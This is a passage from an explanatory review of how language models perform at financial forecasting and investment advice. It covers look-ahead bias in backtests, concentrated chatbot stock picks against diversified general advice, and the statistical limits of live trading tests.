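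Later work is less encouraging. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that GPT's earnings forecasts became worse after its training cutoff. *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts* (Li, Tu and Zhou), which appears to describe the same project, concluded that language models could not yet replace analysts, particularly for companies with poor disclosure. *Caution Ahead* (2025) attributes much of AI models' apparent success in accounting and finance to look-ahead bias and reports that their numerical reasoning was extremely poor. Numerical reasoning has improved a lot since then, but that doesn't remove look-ahead bias from old backtests.

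The status of the earnings study is also in some doubt. The policy site SUERF has temporarily withdrawn a brief by Kim and colleagues on the same subject for revision, at the author's request. The same three researchers withdrew a different paper, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), in October 2025, after a co-author could not replicate its key results. That paper was about using ChatGPT to summarise company reports, and its withdrawal doesn't show that anything is wrong with the earnings study. Still, the 60% figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

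Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, applied a similar approach to currencies. Izadyar gave GPT-4o 174,820 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, with the dates removed, and had it classify each as likely to strengthen or weaken the currency. Buying the currencies with the best balance of good news and selling those with the worst gave a Sharpe ratio above 0.7.

Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each release, and an average of 5.6% of its guesses were right. With 29 possible years, random guessing would be right about 3.4% of the time, so the model recognised very little. Izadyar also built a portfolio from what the model could remember about monthly currency returns, and found that the portfolio's returns were unrelated to the main strategy's. The portfolio check is more useful because it tests whether remembered returns could explain the profit, even if the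 model can't date the releases.

### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a general way to detect the problem. They treat a forecast as an honest expectation plus contamination:

$$\text{forecast} = \mu + \gamma L \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the best estimate from the information available at the time, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. L is the strength of the model's memory of that company on that date, and γ is the model's tendency to use such memories in a forecast. Both L and γ range from 0 to 1.

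Suppose the news about a share justifies expecting a rise of 0.5%, and the share actually rises by 4.5%. The surprise is 4 percentage points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the model will forecast 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.1%. Its error is 2.4 points, while a forecaster using only the news would be off by 4. The model looks more skilful only because part of the surprise has leaked into its forecast. If either L or γ is zero, the model also forecasts 0.5% and has no advantage.

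To measure L, Gao and colleagues give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They read off the probability it assigns to each answer and add the first two together:

$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

The prompt contains no news, so any confidence must come from training. On 28 July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the name, ticker and date, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

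Llama-3.3-70B has a training cutoff of December 2023. For share prices between 2012 and 2023, L was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases, and in about 42% the model put almost all the probability on "unknown". For 2024, L was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases, because the training text could not include outcomes that had not yet happened. When L is zero, the contamination disappears however large γ is.

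A high L indicates confident recall, but the recall can be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the recalled direction predicted the actual return. It did, but a typical difference in the strength and direction of recall went with a difference in return of only 0.127 percentage points, about 3% of the returns' standard deviation. Kodak is thus an extreme case, and the model's recall was probably poor on most days with a high L.

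To test whether it uses what it remembers, the model was asked to rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines as bad, neutral or good. If memory helps, the ratings should predict the next day's return better when L is high. Each step up in the rating went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when L was zero and 0.303 points higher when L was 1. The average over all headlines was 0.21, so about two thirds of the apparent skill remained where the model remembered nothing.

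Bigger news could also explain the difference. Models remember dramatic days, and a headline on such a day might predict more even for a reader with no memory of it. Gao and colleagues point out that the link between L and accuracy was no longer significant in 2024, but L was close to zero for every company that year. Those near-zero values are convincing evidence that L measures exposure during training. They also left no high-memory days to compare with the rest, so the 2024 test can't show whether the earlier boost came from memory or from bigger news.

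The amount of contamination also depends on the question. In a second application, the same model read transcripts of earnings calls and predicted the companies' spending on buildings and equipment two quarters later. L was above 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases, presumably because the press writes far less about quarterly spending than about share prices. A typical increase in L raised the forecast's predictive effect by 12%, compared with 32% for headlines.

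In both applications, the model's forecasts still had some value after the cutoff. In 2024, each one-step increase in the headline rating was associated with a next-day return 0.436 points higher, about twice the earlier average. A discussant therefore argues in the slides *Discussion* (2026) that researchers should separate predictability from look-ahead bias. The 2024 result is also somewhat at odds with Lopez-Lira and Tang's idea that adoption was eroding the gains, although the two teams used different models, headlines and measures. The effect for the spending forecasts fell by more than half after the cutoff, from 0.547 to 0.230 percentage points, but the later sample covered only three quarters.

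### Models that stop in the past

The cleanest way to prevent look-ahead bias is to train a model only on text from before the period being tested. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected no later than its own year, and restricted the examples used to teach it to follow instructions to the same period.

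They then had the models rate 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to the model trained on text up to the previous year. In the contaminated test, the newest model rated all the headlines. They ran the same comparison on PIT-4B, another family of models with yearly cutoffs.

The results are in basis points of next-day return per standard deviation of the ratings, so a result of 30 means that a rating one standard deviation better went with a return 0.30 percentage points higher.

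| Model | Clean test | Contaminated test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 91% |
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 86% |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 4.9 | 5.9 | 83% |
| PIT-4B, trained to follow instructions | 5.9 | 9.7 | 61% |

The two strongest models kept roughly nine tenths of their performance without access to future information. For PIT-4B, look-ahead bias added only 3.1 basis points. This is good evidence that, at least for models of this size, most of the result comes from reading the news and a small part from memory. The comparison measures how well ratings predict returns before trading costs, so it doesn't show that investors could have kept the gains.

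Yan and colleagues also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 40.1 basis points for PIT-4B and 26.4 for the instruction-trained DatedGPT. These figures come from a regression that measures what the newest model's rating adds to the clean model's rating. The premium is hard to interpret because a second opinion can add information without any hindsight. If two readers without hindsight each misjudge some headlines, their combined view will predict returns better than either alone, and the regression will show a premium for the second reader. The plain difference between the tests is a better guide to how much memory inflated the results.

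The main limitation is size. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and PIT-4B has 4 billion, while Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion and today's leading models are probably even larger. Larger models can store more, so they may gain more from memory. Nobody has trained a leading model separately for each past year, because it would cost too much.

### Longer histories and a failed filter

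Even a model without hindsight can look better than it is if the researcher tests it on a favourable set of shares or years. A common example is survivorship bias, which comes from testing only companies that are in an index at the end of the period, as the study of r/wallstreetbets buy signals did.

FINSABER, a framework for testing trading strategies based on language models, addresses these problems by using twenty years of data and a wider range of shares. In its tests, much of the strategies' reported advantage disappeared. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that FINSABER's creators attributed the earlier gains to survivorship and look-ahead bias. This doesn't contradict the DatedGPT results, because a model's reading of the news may help predict the next day's prices even if a complete strategy built on that model fails to beat the market over two decades.

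Roy and colleagues tried to correct backtests by filtering out forecasts that came from the model's memory. They used membership inference, which estimates whether a model saw a piece of text in training, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. Their data covered seven models and 50 large US companies from 2019 to mid-2024. In March 2026 they reported that the filter improved the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11.

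After peer reviewers commented, they re-examined the experiment and withdrew that claim. They had deducted trading costs from the rival strategies but not from their own. They had also annualized the returns as though the test dates were consecutive days rather than about three weeks apart, which inflated every Sharpe ratio several times over. Because of a rounding problem, the filter removed nothing in more than half the cases. Once they corrected these mistakes, no version of the filter beat the unfiltered forecasts after adjusting for risk. Dropping the weakest model worked better than any version of the filter.

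The detection scores failed for a more general reason. Roy and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which models had a given date in their training text. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, some raw scores reached 0.99. But models differ in how much probability they assign to text of any kind, and the scores mostly reflected those differences. After Roy and colleagues put every model on the same scale, the results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is practically chance.

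This means that nobody can yet remove the remembered forecasts from a contaminated backtest and trust the rest. It doesn't discredit Gao and colleagues' method, which tests memory by asking the model directly about a date instead of inferring it from surprise. Roy and colleagues also qualify their negative result, estimating that they would have needed about 862 useful trading days to detect an effect of the size they saw, when they had 277.

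Hiding companies' names, another kind of filter, can remove too much information. Roy and colleagues cite research which found that this loss can harm a forecast more than look-ahead bias does. An analyst who knows a company sells ice cream, for example, will read a poor winter quarter differently from one who sees only the figures.

### Reading a backtest

A backtest can be strong evidence against a method. If a model fails to beat the index over years covered by its training data, even with whatever it remembers of them, there is little reason to expect it to do better next year. Good results need much more scrutiny. They are informative if the test period falls after the training cutoff, the sample includes companies that later failed, and the researcher has deducted costs and disclosed how many versions of the method they tried.

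Even then, good results show only that the model's output contained useful information, not that its written reasons produced the forecast. To test whether they did, a researcher has to vary the inputs or the method, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared a simple prompt with one that required ratios and trends.

Private investors should be especially wary of backtests they run in a chatbot. Someone might ask a chatbot which shares it would have bought in January 2021 and be impressed by the answer, but its training data probably covers the shares that later did well, or it can look them up. The same caution applies to an app that advertises how its AI "would have performed" over the past ten years.

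The shortage of clean data is difficult to overcome. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, about the level Izadyar reports, needs roughly eight years of results to reach a t-statistic of about 2 (0.7 times the square root of eight), the usual standard for considering luck an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o's training cutoff was October 2023 and Izadyar's data ended in October 2024, which leaves one clean year. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the clean period starts over, and investors will have moved on to other models long before any one model has eight clean years. Recording predictions in advance avoids the contamination but takes just as long.

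## What stocks and funds chatbots recommend

Since August 2025, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan have asked chatbots for stock portfolios every day and recorded the answers before anyone could know how the shares would perform, which avoids the look-ahead bias of a backtest. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026) found that the chatbots chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The portfolios held few stocks and didn't earn statistically significant abnormal returns.

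When other researchers asked chatbots for general financial advice, the chatbots mostly recommended diversified funds and saving more. The findings are compatible because someone trying to beat the market needs different advice from someone looking after their savings.

### Portfolios meant to beat the market

*AI managed household portfolios* tested ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, according to a summary on the website Altiorem. Some prompts asked for a buy-and-hold portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over one year. Others asked the chatbot to actively manage an existing portfolio. All the portfolios were hypothetical. In early trials, the wording and tone of a request made no difference to the answers. Carlin and colleagues wanted to know what an untrained household investor would get, as opposed to a professional who can refine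 the question, according to ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers.

ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty stocks and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. Gemini's portfolios held a median of 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up an average of 40.9% of the AI portfolios, and many other industries didn't appear.

A narrow portfolio carries risk from events at single companies, such as a failed product or a lawsuit. Suppose such events give each stock's yearly return a standard deviation of 30%, and they strike each company independently. If $w_i$ is the share of the money in stock i, company events give the whole portfolio a standard deviation of

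$$30\% \times \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

This risk is 1.3% for 500 equal holdings and 6.7% for twenty. With 20% in Nvidia and the rest split equally among nineteen other stocks, it rises to 8.1%. For 4.5 equal holdings, roughly the number Gemini recommended, it is 14%. The true figures for the AI portfolios would be higher, because the same news often affects all the chip companies at once. Investors can't expect higher returns for bearing this risk, since anyone can remove most of it by buying a broad fund.

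The portfolios also became more concentrated as the chatbots managed them. This can happen without any trades, because stocks that outperform the rest become a larger share of the portfolio. If a stock that makes up 20% of a portfolio gains 50% while the others stay flat, its share grows to 27%.

ChatGPT 5.0 replaced 3.13% of its active portfolio each day, and Claude replaced 9.05%. At those rates, over about 250 trading days, ChatGPT would replace its whole portfolio about eight times and Claude about 23 times. If each replacement cost 0.1% of the amount replaced, an investor who followed Claude would lose about 2.3% a year to trading costs. Altiorem's summary also gives average holding periods of one to five days, but the daily turnover rates imply 11 to 32 days, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or measure something else.

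### A beta of 1.6 in a rising market

When Carlin and colleagues set no limit on risk, the chatbots' portfolios had an average beta of 1.6. Such a portfolio will usually beat a rising market even if the person or program that chose it has no skill. If its return depends only on its beta, then

$$\text{portfolio return} = \text{safe rate} + \beta \times (\text{index return} - \text{safe rate})$$

Suppose safe savings pay 4% a year.

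| Index return | Return with a beta of 1.6 | Excess return |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.6% | +9.6 points |
| 10% | 13.6% | +3.6 points |
| 4% | 4.0% | 0 |
| −10% | −18.4% | −8.4 points |
| −20% | −34.4% | −14.4 points |

If a chatbot's picks return 13.6% in a year when the index gains 10%, an investor could have made the same return by borrowing 60 cents at 4% for every dollar of their own and putting all the money into an index fund. A user might mistake the extra 3.6 points for good stock picking. Both portfolios would lose 18.4% if the index fell by 10%.

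The AI portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.748 percentage points over six months, a difference significant at the 5% level. But they had a beta of 1.6, so their higher market exposure alone would account for that difference if the index beat the risk-free rate by 2.9 percentage points over the same period. If the index did better than that, the portfolios earned less than their risk warranted.

Carlin and colleagues adjusted returns differently, by comparing each stock with a group of companies of similar size, past-year return and ratio of book value to market value. (Book value is what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts.) If a stock rises by 12% and the group by 11%, only 1 percentage point counts as abnormal. This matters because the chatbots mostly chose large companies with high returns over the past year and low book-to-market ratios (0.24 on average, compared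 with 0.71 for companies in general). After the adjustment, the excess return fell to 0.644%, which chance could easily explain. The method doesn't match companies by beta, so some of the remaining 0.644% may be compensation for market risk.

This is good evidence against large gains from stock picking, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of skill. The project had run for less than a year, so it covers only one full, non-overlapping six-month period. The short run also limits confidence in the statistical significance of the 1.748%, even though the method allows for returns that are correlated over time.

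High beta is also a reasonable response to the request. A user who asks only to beat the index over one year hasn't said that a large loss would matter more than a narrow miss. Stocks usually earn more than safe savings over a year, so a high-beta portfolio has a good chance of beating the index. On 2 January 2026, Carlin and colleagues added a prompt that required a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, and the chatbots persistently recommended portfolios near the top of that range. They could evidently adjust the risk when asked, but a household investor who has never heard of beta is unlikely to ask for this.

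### Attention or size?

The average company in the AI portfolios had 156,800 news articles about it, compared with 16,500 for the average company in Compustat, a database of company accounts. The press reported this difference as "nearly ten times".

However, the chosen companies were also about fifteen times as large by market value as the average company. Relative to their size, they had about 40% less news coverage than the average company. A program that bought the largest technology companies without reading any news would also pick heavily covered stocks. The tenfold difference in news coverage therefore can't show by itself that attention caused the recommendations.

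Carlin and colleagues separated attention from a company's other features using fractional logit regressions, a statistical method for explaining quantities between 0 and 1, such as a stock's share of a portfolio. These regressions can estimate how much a recommendation changes with news coverage among companies of similar size and past returns. The researchers concluded that a company's ability to attract attention within corporate news was a major driver of the recommendations.

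That is better evidence than the averages, but it can't prove causation. Suppose two chip companies are equally large and have had equal returns, but one has launched a product that will probably raise its profits. Journalists will write more about that company, and a careful analyst may also prefer it. A regression that doesn't measure the product's prospects will attribute the recommendation to the news coverage. Economists call this problem endogeneity. The author's reply to a reader of a CFA Institute article on attention bias raises the same problem about chatbots that repeatedly send consumers to the same dominant platforms, which may be popular partly because they are good. The comparison is especially difficult for the largest companies, because there is no company like Nvidia that the press ignores.

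The experiment by Mai and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it changed only the amount of coverage. The extra coverage swayed three of four models but not GPT-5.2, one of the models that Carlin and colleagues tracked. Attention probably influences many recommendations, but the size of the effect in the newer models is uncertain.

If many users get the same recommendations, their buying could push up prices for a while and make the recommendations look better than they are. The CFA Institute cites research by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh, who found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release.

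### Where to put 10,000 dollars

Concentration also appears when the user doesn't ask to beat the market. In *Biased echoes*, a 2025 study in PLOS ONE, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann wrote prompts in which a fictional investor asked where to put 10,000 dollars. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. Each prompt asked for a table of investments with their names, ticker symbols and amounts. The researchers gave each of the nine versions to ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini ten times, producing 270 portfolios, and compared these with a global Vanguard stock fund.

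The chatbots allocated over 93% of their stock investments to US companies, compared with 59% for the fund. They also put 5 percentage points more into technology than the fund did, and 8 points more into consumer companies whose sales rise and fall with the economy. Over 51% of the recommended investments were individual stocks or funds whose managers choose what to buy. The average fees were also higher.

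The preference for US shares is easier to defend than the active choices. The prompt gave the amount in dollars and named no country, so a chatbot could reasonably assume the user was American. Many Americans choose to hold mostly US shares, so a world fund isn't the only sensible benchmark for them. But this doesn't explain why over half the money went into active choices when the user hadn't asked for any. The request for ticker symbols might explain a little, since it favours investments that trade on an exchange over a savings account.

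Winder and colleagues also report that the chatbots chased trends, as measured by the share of money in the three stocks that investors had traded most over the previous three months. That share reached 27.92% for one chatbot, against 9% for the world fund. A stock can be heavily traded because it is large or because its price is collapsing, so the share measures popularity better than momentum. The chatbots did adjust to the investor's wishes here, with a share as low as 0.67% for cautious investors and as high as 38.18% for bold ones.

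Over the 18 months from July 2023, the Sharpe ratios of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios didn't differ significantly from the fund's. Copilot's were significantly lower, especially for cautious investors. Winder and colleagues suggest that the boom in technology shares helped ChatGPT and Gemini, which makes their lack of any advantage over the fund more meaningful. The result for Copilot is less clear because the researchers treated savings accounts and other holdings without a price as earning nothing. These made up only 7% of holdings, but savings accounts paid interest at the time, so the assumption would lower the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that sensibly included one.

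Winder and colleagues then tried to improve ChatGPT's advice by adding a sentence to the prompt. Saying that the investor didn't want to pay management fees had little effect on fees, and over 48% of the money still went into active investments. They got much better results with a broader sentence that listed common mistakes to avoid, such as poor diversification, clusters of similar investments and active management. This reduced the share in active investments by over 32%, brought the share in heavily traded stocks down to about the fund's level, and lowered the US share to about 80%. It also cut average fees by more than 0.06% a year, or $6 on $10,000.

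ChatGPT 3.5 could produce a more diversified portfolio but didn't by default. The improvement is less useful than it looks, because the sentence given to the chatbot contains most of the answer. An investor who already knows that clusters and active management are common mistakes needs the advice less.

These were early chatbots. Winder and colleagues repeated the basic test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old as well. They asked for 90 portfolios and found the same problems, with even more money in the favoured industries and higher fees.

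### Portfolios that suit the investor

A broader comparison of models gave more favourable results. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country, investment experience, gender and interest in sustainable investing. They concluded that the models could generally give suitable advice, because the portfolios took account of important differences between investors. Larger models did this better, and their portfolios were easier to put into practice.

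Suitability is a different standard from the one Winder and colleagues applied. A portfolio suits a cautious investor if it takes little risk, even if most of its shares come from one country. Fieberg and colleagues found signs of home bias, investors' habit of preferring companies from their own country, but no evidence of discrimination by gender.

The portfolios historically performed about as well as professionally managed ones. Look-ahead bias may have inflated that result. But the portfolios did not need exceptional returns to be suitable, and matching a professional manager would be a good result for someone who can't afford one.

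### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

Researchers wrote the prompts in all these studies, and they may ask clearer questions than ordinary users do. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write their own prompts. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options.

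Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation gives GPT-5.2 a prompt from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's finances. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words, and a smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then draws random changes in pay, employment and investment returns before the next year begins.

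In one example, a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved writes that they struggle to justify spending money and would like to enjoy life more. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping three to six months of essential expenses in safe savings, investing automatically in cheap, broad index funds, and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. The smaller model translated this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving. Of the savings, $12,445 went into diversified stock funds, $5,400 into safe assets, and nothing into individual stocks.

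In an earlier draft by Choukhmane and colleagues, about a third of the people surveyed owned no stocks or stock funds, while over 99% of the simulated people owned some. Stocks made up about 65% of the recommended portfolios on average, compared with about 30% of the real ones, and the recommended share fell after age 45. This roughly matches standard economic theory, in which younger people can hold more stocks because they have many years of future pay to fall back on. More than a fifth of real people in every age group had less than $10,000, but nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

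GPT-5.2 recommended some individual stocks. About 35% of the simulated people held them by retirement, but those holdings averaged only 2% to 3% of their wealth. By contrast, ChatGPT 5.0 kept 18% to 20% in Nvidia alone when asked to beat the market.

The large improvements come from following the advice year after year, which few people would do perfectly. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied the advice once to each person's real finances, the share of people who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of wealth in stocks rose by about 5 points.

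### What GPT-5.2 gets wrong about saving

A plan can use sensible funds and still call for too much saving. The simulated people saved so much that the economic model could explain their behaviour only if they valued satisfaction next year 3.4% more than the same satisfaction today. At that rate, a pleasure thirty years away would be worth 2.7 times as much as the same pleasure now, and very few people have such preferences. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people often fail to reach them, but someone who follows the advice exactly will cut their spending more than they need to.

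The advice also relied heavily on rules of thumb. Thirty-one percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at most 4% of the person's savings, in line with a popular rule. In the economic model, almost everyone withdrew more than that.

When people lost their jobs and their income fell by roughly half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even if they had plenty of accessible savings. This is a serious mistake, since covering such a loss is one of the main purposes of an emergency fund. GPT-5.2 also focused on where to put new savings and seldom told people to rebalance their existing portfolios, so these drifted with the market.

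Choukhmane and colleagues got better advice from GPT-5.2 when they wrote their own prompt. It listed the person's finances, gave expected investment returns and tax rules, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime financial planning. The advice relied less on round numbers, kept spending steadier, and implied a more realistic level of patience. But the prompt didn't lead to more rebalancing.

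### Who gets different advice

When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with prompts from people who knew more about finance than from people who knew less. The gap was similar between people who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance before, and between men and women. MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where most of the research team works, suggests that people may need guidance on asking better financial questions.

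The 5% may overstate the loss from poor prompts. GPT-5.2 recommended that women and people with less financial knowledge hold a smaller share in stocks. Stocks have higher average returns because they carry more risk, so a person who wrote that they feared losses may have received less profitable but more suitable advice. GPT-5.2 also advised people without experience of AI to save less, which isn't obviously worse advice, since it tends to recommend saving too much.

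Part of the difference between the advice given to men and women is harder to justify. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added a label such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't mention gender. About two thirds of the gender gap in diversified stock funds came from what men and women had written, and the other third came from the label. A woman and a man who ask the same question can therefore get different advice. Labels for race made essentially no difference. The gender finding conflicts with that of Fieberg and colleagues, perhaps because the two teams tested different models with different methods.

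### Why the same kind of model gives such different answers

Newer models can't explain the contrast between concentrated stock picks and diversified funds, because Carlin and colleagues included ChatGPT 5.2 and Choukhmane and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for their main results. Choukhmane's team also got similar results from Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

The requests have different right answers. An index fund can't beat its index, since it holds the same shares and charges a fee. Someone who asks for stocks that will beat the index has ruled out the investment that most experts would recommend. A chatbot could still explain that the goal is unrealistic, but it can only meet the request by recommending a risky bet on particular companies. People in the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues asked how to divide money between stocks and safer options, and a diversified fund is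 a good answer to that question.

Requests for general advice and requests for stock picks probably also draw on different training text. Personal finance guides repeatedly tell readers to build an emergency fund, avoid high fees and buy index funds. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, calls ChatGPT a "Boglehead", a follower of John Bogle, who founded Vanguard and promoted cheap index funds. Articles about beating the market discuss companies that have recently done well, and in 2025 many of those made chips. If a model repeats the usual opinion in both cases, it will give good general advice and poor stock picks, because the usual opinion about index funds is sound, while a popular stock's price already reflects its popularity.

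Even the good advice may involve little analysis. GPT-5.2 gave round numbers, used the 4% rule and recommended spending cuts after a job loss, which suggests that it was applying familiar rules without working out what the person needed. It did adjust to some facts. When a prompt mentioned worries about inflation or a recession, it recommended saving about 4 percentage points more and holding about 2 points less in stocks. But a person can benefit from a rule of thumb even if the chatbot hasn't calculated anything. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that real investors moved towards index funds after they began using an AI assistant.

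The wording of a prompt seems to matter most when it changes the goal. Carlin and colleagues found that tone made no difference as long as the user wanted to beat the market. In Winder and colleagues' study, a sentence about diversification changed the portfolio considerably. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the gender gap in recommendations of individual stocks, crypto and similar assets came entirely from what the users had written, which is consistent with a model that endorses whatever investment the user mentions.

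A user can easily move from one goal to the other in a single conversation, for example by asking how to invest for retirement, receiving a sensible answer about index funds, and then asking which stocks will do best this year. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues doesn't cover this because every request started a new conversation. The second answer does little damage if the user keeps 95% of their savings in a broad fund and puts 5% into the chatbot's picks. If Nvidia makes up a fifth of those picks, they add only 1% of the user's savings to the stock. If the user moves all their savings into the picks, 20% is in Nvidia, and they would lose a tenth of their savings if the stock fell by half.

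## Live tests of forecasts and trading

Researchers can record a model's forecasts and trades before the outcomes are known, as Carlin and colleagues did with their portfolios. The outcomes can't be in the model's training text, so researchers don't need to hide company names or estimate what the model has memorised. They can also let the model search the web freely, because the news that would reveal the outcomes hasn't been published yet.

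Luck and market conditions can still distort the result. A model that always picks chip companies will look skilful in a year when chip shares soar. Organisers also can't rerun a live test on an earlier market, so they can test the model only in the conditions that happen to follow.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a model has real skill, and its portfolio beats the index by 0.5% a month on average. If that excess return has a standard deviation of 2.5%, the monthly information ratio is 0.2. This is about 0.7 a year, an excellent record for a professional fund manager. After n months, the expected t-statistic is

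$$t = 0.2 \times \sqrt{n}$$

The expected t-statistic reaches 2 when n is (2/0.2)² = 100 months, so the test takes more than eight years. Even then, the test will miss the skill about half the time, because luck will push the measured t-statistic below 2. An 80% chance of detecting the skill requires about 200 months.

| Length of test | Expected t-statistic if the monthly ratio is 0.2 | Monthly ratio needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
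|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| Six weeks | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| 7.5 months | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Ten months | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100 months | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's test of Spanish shares lasted ten months, and most live tests are shorter. Measuring returns daily instead of monthly doesn't reduce the time needed to detect an excess return. It gives about 21 times as many observations, but the average excess return is also 21 times smaller, while its standard deviation is only about 4.6 times smaller, so the two effects cancel out.

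### A thousand companies every night

The most impressive live result comes from Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. Before each trading day, starting in April 2025, they had a leading American chatbot rate every company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US companies. The chatbot searched the web and selected its own sources. It answered a ten-part questionnaire about news, earnings and likely prices, and scored each share from −5 to +5. Chen and Pu don't name the chatbot. They always used its latest version, so the model changed during the test.

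Each morning, a hypothetical portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring shares at the opening price, weighted by market value, and held them until the next morning. By January 2026 it had gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. Chen and Pu report an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46.

The regressions cover 158 trading days, about 7.5 months. A t-statistic of 2.46 over that time corresponds to a monthly ratio of 0.9, more than four times that of the excellent fund manager above. Luck or an incomplete adjustment for risk probably produced some of the result, though the chatbot may really have been that good.

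The draft also reports an alpha of 0.184% in the text but 0.334% (t-statistic 2.96) in the regression tables. Chen and Pu call the draft preliminary and update their results online, so the text and tables may come from different versions. The lower alpha fits the reported gain of 50% better, because the average daily return in the tables would compound to at least 75% over 158 days.

The adjustment for market risk is a bigger problem. Chen and Pu estimate the portfolio's beta at about 0.3 and conclude that the chatbot preferred defensive shares. But the portfolio held Broadcom on 63% of days and Nvidia on 61%, and neither is a defensive share. Chen and Pu also report betas of only 0.43 for the 100 highest-ranked shares and 0.42 for the 100 lowest-ranked, although the average beta across the market has to be about 1.

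The likely cause is a difference in timing. Chen and Pu measure the portfolio's return from one day's open to the next, while the standard data on market returns run from one day's close to the next. If the whole market jumps overnight, the portfolio records the jump a day before the market data do. The regression then doesn't match the two movements and counts some of the ordinary market return as alpha.

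This could matter a lot, because the market was gaining about 0.15% a day. If the portfolio's true beta was 1.2, the correction would lower the alpha by about 0.13 percentage points, from 0.184% to roughly 0.05% using the figure in the text, or from 0.334% to roughly 0.2% using the one in the tables. The portfolio beat the index by a wide margin, but nobody can tell from the draft how much of that margin came from stock picking.

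Trading costs are less of a problem than for many daily strategies because these shares are easy to trade. The portfolio replaced about 57% of its companies each day. At 0.05% per dollar traded, this turnover would cost about 0.06% a day, a third of the alpha given in the text.

A private investor would find the method hard to copy, though, because it takes about 1,000 conversations every night. A single conversation about a share also gives a rather unreliable score. Chen and Pu repeated the question about 350 times for each of 30 companies, and the averages had a correlation of only 0.63 with the single answers in the main test.

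### Good news and bad news

Chen and Pu conclude that the chatbot could identify winners but not losers, because the alpha of its lowest-ranked shares was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that good news online is clear because every source describes strong earnings or a large contract in much the same way. Bad news is harder to read because companies emphasise whatever is still going well, and people on social media encourage one another to buy after a share price falls.

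That explanation is plausible, but there may be nothing to explain. In the tables, the 20 lowest-ranked shares had an alpha of −0.129% a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.38% to +0.12%. So the data are compatible with no effect, or with losses larger than the gains Chen and Pu claim for the winners. The lowest-ranked portfolio ended the period roughly where it began, while the index rose 26%. An appendix to the same draft describes this as success in flagging short-term losers.

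The explanation also fits the winners poorly. If good news is clear to a chatbot, it should be clear to investors too, and the share price should reflect it before the market opens. Chen and Pu would have to explain why investors were slow to react.

Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite pattern, with prices drifting most after bad news. The two results might be compatible, because Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 the headlines, while Chen and Pu's chatbot had to find the news among the reassuring posts. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the official announcements of the companies it ranked lowest and seeing whether its ranking improved. Chen and Pu also kept the written analysis behind every score, so they could check whether the chatbot repeated companies' reassurances.

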